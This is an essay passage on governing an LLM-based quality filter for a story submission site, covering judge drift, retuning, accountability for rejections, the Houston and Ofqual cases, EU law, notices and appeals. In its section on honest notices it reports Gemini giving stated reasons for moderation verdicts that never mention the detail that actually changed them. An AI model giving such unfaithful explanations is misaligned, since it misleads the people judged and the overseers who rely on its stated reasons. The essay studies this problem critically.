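The majority verdict causes the opposite problem, because each rater helped to form it and the judge didn't. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A rater differs from the majority only when both other raters disagree with them, so each rater matches it 84% of the time. The judge matches it only 74% of the time, although it is as accurate as the raters. If the raters' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit would be 80%, and the judge would set off a false alarm.

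Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by leaving out one rater at a time. They compare both the judge and the omitted rater with the remaining raters, so neither has helped set the standard. In the example, both would agree with any other rater 68% of the time. Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and normally every rater must label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to collections in which different people label different items, and reports that about 100 items are often enough.

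No alarm went off during Netflix's five-week test, so nobody knows how well its process for responding to alarms works in practice. The experiments lasted months, but the system is meant to cope with changes over years. Netflix also keeps its criteria secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are good.

The weekly reading was useful even when there was no alarm. Raters found comparisons between stand-up comedians whose shows had similar labels but came from very different cultures, and explanations that met all three criteria but were confusing. Problems like these are in the rubric, so they may not affect the agreement scores. Somebody on the essay site should therefore read the weekly sample as well as check the numbers.

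### When to retune, and on which stories

Engineers retune a judge by revising its instructions until its verdicts better match recent human labels. They can do this on a schedule or only when the judge makes too many mistakes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on shopping-chatbot conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 conversations, and the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring ones changed abruptly after the 214th.

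The schedule retuned the judge after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 items. The alternative was a trigger that retuned it whenever the judge's average error over the latest 20 or 50 items reached a limit. When the researchers revised only the rubric, the judge's typical error was 0.53 points with the schedule and 0.47 with the most sensitive trigger. Seven of the eight trigger settings did at least as well as the schedule. But the most sensitive setting also retuned the judge most often, and this part of the study used only one judge and one kind of change.

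A sensitive trigger would cause more trouble on the essay site, where a person should approve each revision. Suppose the judge normally disagrees with the editor on 10% of stories, and the site retunes it after at least 4 disagreements in a batch of 20. About 13% of batches would set off the trigger by chance. Requiring at least 10 disagreements in a batch of 50 would reduce that to about 2%, but the site would take longer to notice a real problem. The trigger should start an investigation, because retuning is the wrong response if the raters have changed.

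Retuning on recent items can make a judge too specialised. By default, Kleinkop and colleagues retuned the judge on the items that had arrived since the last revision and tested the new instructions on the batch before that. In one set of runs, the retuned judge's error was 58% lower than the original judge's just before the mix of items changed, 12% higher just afterwards, and 25% lower by the end. The researchers suspect that the judge had adapted too closely to the earlier items, but they haven't proved it.

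The essay site can reduce this risk by retuning on a mixture of recent disagreements and older stories chosen at random. If it retuned only on a month of ghost stories, the judge might start to treat a haunted house as a sign of quality. The site should keep its anchor stories out of the mixture, or the judge may do well on them without having improved on anything else. It should also expect slower progress than in the experiment, where correct scores arrived immediately, because an editor may take weeks to label a batch and will get some labels wrong.

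### When raters and judge drift together

When Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, the raters follow the new version and the engineers retune the judge to match it. This keeps the raters and the judge up to date, but since both follow the revised guidelines, their agreement can't show whether the revision was a good idea.

Suppose that under the essay site's new guidelines, a narrator's private reflections count as padding. Before the change, the raters and the judge each accepted 60 of 100 anchor stories and agreed on 96. Now they each accept 48 and still agree on 96. The agreement score is the same, but the site rejects at least 12 stories it used to accept, some of which may be very good memoirs. The site can detect this only by comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

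A shared change can also be an improvement. At Meta, Luo and Gao found that human reviewers and automated judges both became more accurate as they learned from the same corrections. They measured this with independent audits, although they had to revise the human reference labels too. They also warn that raters can agree less as they get better. If all the raters used to miss the same fault, they will agree less when some start to notice it.

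Raters' labels can drift towards the judge's even if nobody revises the guidelines. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that raters who saw an LLM's suggested labels often adopted them. The suggestions didn't make the raters faster, and the LLM appeared much more accurate when the researchers tested it against the resulting labels. The essay site should therefore hide the judge's verdict until a rater has given their own.

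That may not be enough if the raters have spent months reading the judge's comments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which working with a biased AI system made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was larger than when people worked with each other, and participants were often unaware of it. A few raters who never see the judge's output would give the site a useful comparison.

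The site can also change the raters and the judge one at a time. After a revision, the raters first regrade some old stories, and the editor reads those whose verdicts have changed. The engineers retune the judge only if the editor prefers the new verdicts.

### Correcting the filter

When something goes wrong, the site should find the cause, decide whether to change the standard or the filter, test the correction and have someone approve it. It should also keep the old version and decide whether to rescore past stories. Until it knows the cause, it can delay borderline rejections, since a late answer harms a writer less than a wrong one.

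Two checks narrow down the cause:

| What has changed | Judge's scores for the anchors | Raters' new verdicts on old stories |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Different | Same |
| The raters | Same | Different |
| The stories | Same | Same |
| The judge and the raters | Different | Different |

If the judge has changed without anyone intending it, the site should return it to its earlier standard by restoring the old version, or by recalibrating or replacing the new one, depending on which of Zhang and Yang's three kinds of change it finds. If the raters have drifted, the site should retrain them and set aside their recent labels, because retuning the judge to match those labels would copy the raters' mistake. If the stories are simply worse, the filter may need no correction.

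The site should revise its standard if a new kind of story has exposed a gap in the rubric, or if the editor's taste has changed and the editor can defend the change. It should then update the anchor labels too, or the judge will seem wrong whenever it follows the new standard. The site should keep the old labels to measure how far the standard has changed.

A test of the correction has to include stories unrelated to the problem. Suppose group-chat stories make up 2% of submissions, and a revised padding rule raises the judge's agreement with the editor on them from 60% to 90%. That adds 0.6 percentage points to overall agreement. If the revision also lowers agreement on all other stories from 90% to 89%, it subtracts 0.98 points, and the site would be better off with the old rule. An exception that applies only to group-chat stories might keep the gain without the loss.

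At Netflix, a person has to review a new rubric before it goes live, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to revert. On the essay site, the reviewer should read some of the stories whose verdicts would change, since an agreement score can hide a shared drift. The site should keep the old model and cut-off with the old rubric, though it can't count on being able to return to a commercial model. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through a study when the supplier withdrew it.

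Once the filter works again, the essay site can easily forget the stories it filtered earlier. In Massachusetts, a temporary technical fault gave about 1,400 of 750,000 school essays the wrong scores, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). If errors that rare were scattered among the site's submissions, a random sample of 300 stories would miss them all more than half the time. The site may therefore learn of a fault only after it has affected many writers.

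When the machine was at fault, the site should usually rescore the stories it affected. The dated anchor scores show roughly when the fault began, and the saved scores show which verdicts it could have changed. Suppose the judge scored every story 0.05 too low for three weeks, with a cut-off of 0.6. The site received about 58,000 stories in that time, but only those with saved scores from 0.55 to just under 0.6 could have failed because of the fault. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is about 2,900 stories. If the fault had changed how the judge ranked the stories, instead of lowering every score equally, the site would have to rescore all 58,000.

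A deliberate change of standard is different, because the old verdicts were correct under the standard that applied at the time. The site doesn't have to reopen them all, but it can invite writers to resubmit stories that the new standard might accept. If it compares average scores from before and after a change, it should first put them on the same scale. When Sunkavalli simulated a switch between two versions of Claude Sonnet, the same essays appeared to get worse by 133 points out of 1,000. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all the false decline.

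## Deciding who answers for the standard

Suppose a writer sends the essay site a story about a hotel porter who says the same sentence to every guest until the last one, when he can't finish it. The editor would have loved it, but it scores 0.57 and the cut-off is 0.60. The writer gets an email saying the story isn't well enough written, and writes back to ask who decided that.

The question could mean four things. The writer may want to know who *caused* the rejection, meaning that the story would have passed if they had acted differently. The writer may want to know who had *control* over it, which takes both the power to change the result and enough knowledge to see that it needed changing. The writer may also want to know who had the *authority* to decide what counts as good writing on the site, or may want somebody to *explain* the verdict and put it right.

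People use "accountable" for several different roles, but an engineer who can move a filter's cut-off in a minute may have no right to decide how good a story must be. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that people are accountable when they have an enforceable duty to explain themselves to a *forum*, such as an oversight committee, that can question, judge and possibly punish them.

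### Tracing one rejection

The site's engineers investigate the porter story and find that five parties contributed to its rejection.

| Who | Part in the rejection | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, who wrote the rubric | Was still using the first version of "no padding", without the exception for repetition. With the exception, the story scores 0.62. | That some good stories repeat themselves | The rubric |
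| Raters, who labelled the test stories | Followed the guidelines and marked every refrain as padding, so the judge's mistakes looked correct | That some of the refrains worked | Their labels, or the guidelines if they had complained |
| Model supplier | Updated the model without warning. The old version gives the story 0.61. | That scores might shift, but not how this site's would | The model, and whether to warn customers |
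| Engineer, who set the cut-off | Chose 0.60 instead of 0.55 | How many good test stories scored just under 0.60 | The cut-off |
| Company that runs the site | Decided that nobody would read rejected stories, and approved the email | That some rejections would be wrong | The staffing, the email and the choice of supplier |

Asking who caused the rejection doesn't narrow the list much, because the editor, the supplier and the engineer could each have saved the story by acting differently. The company could have saved it by paying somebody to read it, and the raters might have saved it by questioning the guidelines. Control was also divided, since the supplier could change the model but never saw the story, and the raters, who were in the best position to notice the problem, could change very little.

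Authority over the standard is clearer, because the company hired the editor to decide what good writing is. That made the rubric the editor's to write. The editor should also have set the cut-off, which determines how many poor stories the site will publish to avoid rejecting a good one. By choosing 0.60 alone, the engineer made an editorial decision, probably without meaning to. The company owes the writer the explanation and the remedy, since it invited the story, sent the email and can still publish the story.

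### Four ways to avoid answering

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to cause harm without answering for it, and described four barriers to accountability. She and other researchers revisited those barriers for machine learning in the 2022 paper.

The first barrier is the problem of *many hands*. When many people build a system, the person whose action led most directly to the harm may not be the one who made the important decision. The porter story is a good example, but the engineers traced the causes by rescoring it with one thing changed at a time. Cooper and colleagues also consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet. Tracing them depends on the site's records and on access to the old model.

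Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating *bugs* as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate, whose makers excuse every missed tumour as an expected error. The company could similarly tell the writer that their story was among the 5% of good stories its filter wrongly rejects. But somebody accepted that 5% when they set the cut-off. The rejection also wasn't just bad luck, because the missing exception repeatedly affects stories with refrains.

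A company can also use the computer as a *scapegoat*, for instance by writing "our system did not select your story". Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet, which helps cause a death but doesn't intend it. Many people may accept the excuse. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that the public spreads responsibility across people and machines.

The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. A supplier can keep its model secret as valuable property while using its terms of service to deny responsibility for what the model does. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being accountable (answering for a harm) from being liable (compensating the victim). For some harms with many contributors, they favour strict liability, under which those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody proves them at fault. Compensation would be excessive for one rejected story, but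 by the same reasoning the company should arguably pay for the investigation and the rereading.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Nissenbaum's barriers make responsible people hard to find, but Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, and therefore answers for using it. The manufacturer answers if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes.

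A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on experience that neither the operator nor the manufacturer chose. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, who couldn't have predicted this. He believes society can't realistically give up such machines and will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

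The editor only needed to foresee that a ban on repetition would catch some good stories, and one test story could have shown that, even though nobody could have predicted the porter story's score of 0.57. The judge changed because people at the supplier changed it; it doesn't learn from submissions. The argument applies better to a filter that retrains itself every week on the stories it has accepted, though somebody must have decided to allow that. The essay site, unlike society as a whole, could do without its filter by taking fewer submissions and having people read them.

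Several philosophers deny that there is a gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another person hadn't checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted a warning light. These people can deserve blame even though it is hard to say how much each of them deserves.

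Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that AI creates too many responsible people. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement and an account of the care he took.

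On this view, the editor, the engineer and the company all have to answer for the porter story, and so does the supplier if it had a duty to warn customers about updates. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible parties is hard to deal with in practice. The writer could receive a sincere explanation from each of the four of how carefully they did their part, and still not get the story published.

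This dispute is partly about what "responsible" means. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon think the dispute repeats older arguments, including one about how much reactions such as resentment matter. Somebody can owe the writer an explanation even if nobody deserves resentment.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. An editor with room for only one of two equally good stories might reasonably be glad to leave the choice to a machine or a coin. This argument doesn't help the company here, because the filter rejected a story that the editor would have published.

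### Blame for the nearest person

Even when many people contribute to a failure, the public may blame only one of them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation, and the person blamed is usually the nearest operator, who had little control over the technology.

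One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Elish accepts that this was a fatal mistake, but points out that news reports focused far more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

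The porter story had no operator, so the writer's anger would probably fall on whoever answers the site's email. The danger grows if the company hires an assistant to confirm each rejection. If the filter rejected 1,900 stories a day, an assistant working eight hours would have about 15 seconds for each. The company could then say a person made every final decision, although the assistant couldn't read the stories properly and had no say over the rubric or the cut-off.

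Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of seeing the fault and because investigators had been at work for months before the story became public. The essay site can likewise find out what happened before it tells a writer who was at fault.

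An article on AIhub adds that people in this position prevent failures unnoticed, and the AI gets the credit. If the assistant restores twenty good stories a day that the filter rejected, the site may conclude that the filter makes very few mistakes. The site should count each restored story as an error by the filter.

### Houston's secret scores

A school district in Houston, Texas, judged its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The district chose this standard and bought the scores from SAS, a software company, starting with the 2011–12 school year. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the system placed teachers in five bands, and those who scored below −2 were in the lowest. In 2012, the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's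 contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20% to 25% of them left each year.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district defended the system in court, but it had never audited the scores, and SAS kept the software secret even from the district. Teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change other teachers' scores. Scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fell in different bands, though one expert said there was no meaningful difference between them.

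In May 2017, the judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and whose laboratory samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples independently.

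The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching. The constitution lets governments use imprecise measures, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether the scores were a good measure of teaching.

The district settled that October and paid $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). According to the union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they can't independently test. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and teachers to advise on appraisals.

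The district had the authority to set the standard, but SAS controlled the calculation. By buying the product, the district had left itself unable to give its teachers the explanation it owed them. The essay site would be in the same position if it bought scores from a supplier that wouldn't let it test the model on its own choice of stories.

### England's calculated grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. It said it aimed to give each student a grade that reflected their performance as fairly as possible. According to Ofqual's *Consultation Decisions*, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, on 31 March to have regard to this policy, and Ofqual's board decided the next day to carry it out. Teachers would submit a grade for each student and rank the students in each subject.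 In a letter of 15 April, Ofqual (2020) noted that Williamson had directed it to standardise the teachers' grades across schools. It opened a two-week public consultation on the details the same day.

Ofqual chose the method for carrying out the minister's policy. Its model relied heavily on each school's earlier results. Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A. In a simplified version of the model, a class of 20 would get two As, which would go to the two students the teacher ranked highest. If five students in the class deserved an A, three of them would get a lower grade.

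There was a serious argument for standardising, because without it students with generous teachers would have had an advantage over equally good students with strict ones. Ofqual defended its approach as consistent and fair, and as a way to maintain standards. But correspondence released by Schools Week (2021) includes a warning from before the results came out that students would be judged on their schools' past attainment and that inequality would be "baked into the system".

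The plan included a remedy for students who felt their grade didn't reflect their ability. The Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (Collier was Ofqual's chief regulator) said they should be able to sit an exam as soon as reasonably possible. That wouldn't have helped a student who needed the grade for a university place that autumn.

On 13 August, the day A-level results came out, Williamson restated that the priority was for grades to reflect the work students had put in (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, 2020). Four days later, after widespread protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade if it was higher, and results rose sharply. That December, in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual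 announced three reports on how the calculated, teacher-assessed and final grades had differed.

In Houston, teachers couldn't check whether the software had followed the standard correctly. In England, students would have had good reason to complain even if every calculation had been correct, because the model's standard was partly how well other people had done at the same school. Publishing the formula earlier would have exposed that problem, but solving it required someone with authority over the standard to change it.

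### When a private taste needs a public justification

Magazine editors rarely have to justify their taste, and there are good reasons not to make them. Readers often choose a magazine for its editor's peculiarities. An editor who had to defend every choice to a committee would learn to pick stories that are easy to defend, usually ones that resemble past successes. Publishing is also a form of speech, and an editor who must publish what other people prefer has lost some freedom of speech. Writers benefit too, because if one editor rejects them, they can try another with different prejudices.

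Operators of large websites can make some of the same arguments. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, describes moderation as, in many ways, the product that platforms offer. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, users may leave a site that moderates too little. Choosing what to publish is part of the service, because readers would struggle to find anything good on a site that published everything.

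These arguments are weaker when a writer has nowhere else to go. Houston's teachers couldn't choose another evaluator without changing jobs, and England's students couldn't choose another regulator. Both systems also exercised public power. A private site can come close to this position if it reaches most of a writer's potential readers. A writer rejected by the essay site would lose little if the site had 3% of the audience for new stories, but if it had 80%, the editor's dislike of dialect could keep most of that audience from seeing stories written in it.

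A small magazine that uses the same commercial filter as everyone else has a weaker claim to editorial freedom than one with its own editor, because the filter may not reflect the magazine's taste. The magazine also adds to the harm done when many outlets make the same mistakes.

A gatekeeper should be able to give a purpose for its standard that the people it judges could accept, and show that the filter serves that purpose. It doesn't have to prove that its taste is correct. Some gatekeepers also have legal duties. But the largest outlets will probably become dull if they are allowed to publish only what they can justify to everyone.

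The essay site could avoid much of this conflict by separating access from recommendation. It could publish every story that meets a few entry conditions, such as being the writer's own work, and make them all searchable. The editor could then choose the front page as freely as any magazine editor. The site would have to justify the entry conditions to writers, but not the editor's personal tastes, such as a love of porters. This would help less if almost nobody looked beyond the front page, because stories left off it would have few readers.

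### An owner for the standard

Whatever its size, the site needs someone who can answer for the standard. The simplest arrangement is to make the editor responsible for the standard and an engineer responsible for the model.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and raters' guidelines | Editor, with questions from the raters | Editor |
| Cut-off | Engineer, who estimates both kinds of error at several scores | Editor |
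| New model or version | Engineer, who tests its reliability and lists the changed verdicts | Engineer for the tests, editor for the verdicts |
| Money for human reading and remedies | Editor and engineer | Head of the company |

Different people should do the two jobs because the jobs reward different things. Suppose the judge agrees with the editor on 95% of verdicts about clarity and 70% of verdicts about liveliness. An engineer whose bonus depends on average agreement could raise that average from 82.5% to 95% by dropping liveliness from the rubric, even though this would make the site duller.

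A committee can advise the editor, but it makes a poor owner of the standard. Suppose three editors agree that a story must be clear, lively and well ended, and each thinks it fails on a different one of these points. If they vote on each criterion separately, the story passes every vote by two to one, and the site publishes something that all three would have rejected. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees that if a procedure for decisions of this kind neither leaves a gap in responsibility nor fragments it, one person must be making the decision. Having one person decide makes it clearer who decided, though the proof doesn't show that they will decide better.

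The editor named as owner could easily be blamed for failures they had little control over. The editor therefore needs the power to refuse a change or switch off the filter, and paid time to read stories before signing. The company still owes writers a remedy when the editor makes a mistake. It should also have someone outside the project question the editor regularly. It can replace the editor, but it shouldn't change the rubric without the editor's knowledge.

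The supplier can't own the site's standard, because it may change the model to suit other customers or withdraw it, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. The site's contract should require notice of updates and allow the engineer to test them first. If the supplier refuses, the editor should know that before agreeing to use the model.

Each signed change should record the old and new versions, the reason, the expected effect and the stories the editor read. With this arrangement, the update that lowered the porter story's score would have needed the editor's signature. If 2% of the verdicts it changed involved good stories with refrains, a random sample of 100 changed verdicts would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one. The editor could then have added the exception before the porter story arrived.

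## Giving notice, reasons and an appeal

The writer of the porter story has only an email saying that the story isn't well enough written. To argue with it, the writer needs to know that a filter made the decision, that nobody read the story, and which part of the story lowered the score. The writer also needs a way to reply to a person who can publish the story. A site can offer all this voluntarily, but in the European Union three laws make some of it compulsory for some filters.

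### What European law requires

The law that covers the most websites is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It applies to *hosting services*, which store material at their users' request, and places extra duties on *online platforms*, which also show that material to the public. All hosting services must explain in their terms how they moderate users' material, including any use of algorithms.

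When a host removes or demotes an item because it is illegal or breaks the terms, it must normally give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule and why the item broke it, and how to challenge the decision. Hosts don't have to give reasons to bulk spammers.

Platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, which can't be fully automated. If a platform recommends or ranks items, its terms must set out the main factors and why some matter more than others. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from the duties on complaints and recommendations, but they still have to give reasons.

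A complaints system is of little use if people can't say what went wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain why they were appealing or send evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made promises by their owner, Meta, legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The writer of the porter story would need such a box to explain that the repeated sentence is a refrain.

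The DSA's rules on complaints could change. On 4 December 2026, the Commission began collecting evidence on how the law is working, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027 (*EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. One rejected story would seldom be serious enough. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but they can usually still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. So where the stakes are high enough, a company probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an assistant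 spend 15 seconds approving each automated decision.

The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates students' learning or screens job applicants as high-risk. Makers of such software must test its accuracy and design it to keep logs and let a person oversee it. A student whose grade has serious consequences can ask the school to explain the software's part in the decision.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to both the GDPR and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). They included delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest. The AI part was in force by November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026), so the duties on exam graders have probably not begun. The article doesn't list the GDPR changes among those in force or agreed, so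 Article 22 appears to be unchanged.

Many quality filters fall outside all these rules:

| Filter used in the EU | DSA | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social network hides posts that break its terms | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Software grades school exams | No | Probably, if no person decides the grade | Yes |
| A magazine chooses stories to print | No | Very unlikely | No |
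| A developer chooses web pages to train a language model | No | Very unlikely | No |
| An LLM checks machine-written recommendations | No | No | No |

Developers of general-purpose models have to document how they filter their training data, but they don't have to tell a home inspector that a filter removed the inspector's website.

The essay site falls between the social network and the magazine. It looks like a platform if it displays every story and then hides the weak ones, but more like a magazine if it picks stories in advance. Its duties also depend on the wording of its terms. If they ban badly written stories, the site must give a statement of reasons when it hides one for bad writing. If the site just ranks such stories low, it could argue that nobody broke a rule and that it only has to describe its ranking in general. A site that writes its standard into its terms may therefore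 have to explain more to writers than one that keeps the standard vague.

### When the published rules aren't the ones applied

Facebook's hate speech policy was about 50 words long in 2011. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces its growth to about 300 words in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, after which Meta cut it to roughly 1,300. The newer versions define their terms, list forbidden comparisons and make exceptions, such as for people who quote a slur to condemn it. In legal terms, the policy began as a standard and became more like a set of rules.

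Over the same period, Facebook came to rely more on AI to enforce the policy, and in May 2025 Meta announced that it was testing LLMs for this. Keydar and colleagues argue that an LLM behaves more like a court applying a legal standard, because it weighs the context and reaches an overall verdict. They call its method "rules by the millions", meaning a vast number of learned patterns that combine in ways nobody can list. A user could study all 1,300 words of the policy and still be unable to predict what Facebook will remove.

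To illustrate this, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a short definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim about who owns the American media. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech when it had no source and when it began "According to Steve Bannon", the right-wing political strategist. It labelled the same claim acceptable when it began "According to NYT". They conclude that the model responds systematically to context. Three verdicts are weak evidence of this, since repeating the same prompt can also change a verdict. The experiment also didn't use Facebook's policy or its enforcement system, so it can't show how often Facebook's policy and its enforcement differ.

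There is still good reason to expect automated enforcement to differ from the published rules, as human enforcement does. A model may apply a term differently from its published definition, its training labels may reflect a looser definition, as Perspective's did, or the company may update the model without updating the text.

A filter is easier to check than a moderator because, for each sentence of its published standard, the essay site can write pairs of stories that differ only in the feature the sentence describes. If the site promises that a refrain doesn't count as padding, adding a last line that depends on the repetition should raise the score. If the score doesn't rise, the site should correct the judge or withdraw the promise. Detailed exceptions need this test most, because writers may rely on them.

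### What an honest notice can say

Gemini also gave a reason for each of its three verdicts: the unsourced claim promoted a conspiracy theory, the "NYT" version didn't express hatred, and the "Bannon" version promoted an antisemitic trope. None of these reasons mentioned the source, although it was the only part of the text that had changed. If the source did cause the different verdicts, a user given one of these reasons would not have learned what decided the case. Keydar and colleagues say that an LLM's stated reasoning gives only the impression of explainability.

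The essay site should therefore test a judge's reason before sending it to a writer, by changing the feature it names and scoring the story again. Suppose the porter story passes once the engineers delete the repeated sentence. The site could then write:

> Our automated filter rejected your story, and nobody here has read it. It scored just below our pass mark. It passed when we removed the sentence the porter repeats, so the repetition probably caused the rejection. We aren't advising you to cut it, because the filter sometimes mistakes deliberate repetition for padding. If you think it has, you can reply and tell us why. An editor will then read the whole story and can publish it.

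The warning about advice matters because the deletion that raises the score would ruin the story. Other stories are rejected for being slightly weak on five criteria, and no single change would make them pass. The notice should then state that no single fault was decisive, rather than give the judge's most presentable comment as the reason.

The notice also doesn't say that the story is badly written, since no editor has read it.

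### Appeals and audits

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that regulators focus too much on individual posts. They keep adding rights for users to challenge single decisions, but give little attention to the choices that affect millions of posts, such as how a platform designs its automated removals. Douek called the result "accountability theater" and wanted reform to go beyond correcting errors one at a time.

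Facebook's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions. According to Keydar and colleagues, Facebook argued in one of the first cases that it was irrelevant whether a machine had removed the post, and that the board should look only at the outcome. A board that accepted this argument could restore the post but would learn nothing about the filter, which might be removing others like it.

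The essay site's numbers would support Douek. Suppose it rejects 56,000 stories a month and 5% of those rejections, or 2,800, are mistakes. If 2% of rejected writers appeal, an editor has 1,120 stories to reread, which takes about 37 hours at two minutes each. If those stories are twice as likely as the average rejected story to have been rejected by mistake, the editor will find 112 good ones, or 4% of the mistakes.

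Suppose the editor spends 20 hours reading 600 rejected stories chosen at random. About 30 will be good. If six of those have dialogue without quotation marks, the editor has probably found a fault in the filter, and fixing it would save about 560 stories a month. An audit that includes published stories can also reveal false passes, which nobody appeals against.

But the audit doesn't give the writer of the porter story an answer, and it can miss rare faults, though the writers affected may notice them immediately. Appeals also bring in information the site doesn't have, such as what a dialect word means.

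In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply to Douek, the law professor Kate Klonick accepts that moderation is a system but points out that individual cases are part of it. The reply also disputes Douek's account of earlier research, which rests on eight works, and says that scholars had been describing moderation as a complex system for years. Klonick worries that a choice between individual rights and systemic reform could strip users of protections that took years to win. Klonick also objects to Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation, because it would give the state more control over online speech.

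The two positions are closer than they seem. Douek's central claim, as Klonick quotes it, is that the tools for reform should be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which doesn't require abolishing appeals. Keydar and colleagues recommend both stronger appeals and regular compulsory audits with public results. The essay site can connect appeals with audits by recording why each appeal succeeded and searching past rejections for the same error.

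EFF, an American digital-rights group, also called for both in 2026. In 2020, when platforms were adopting automated moderation during the pandemic, it had argued that such moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal against and temporary. EFF now accepts that automation is permanent and can spare moderators from seeing horrific material. It asks companies to commit to the second version of the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards relaunched in 2021. Under the first principle, companies should remove content automatically only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process.

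The principle, as EFF quotes it, gives no figure, and a filter with a good overall figure can still treat one group badly. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. It therefore wants regular audits for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and audits of outside suppliers.

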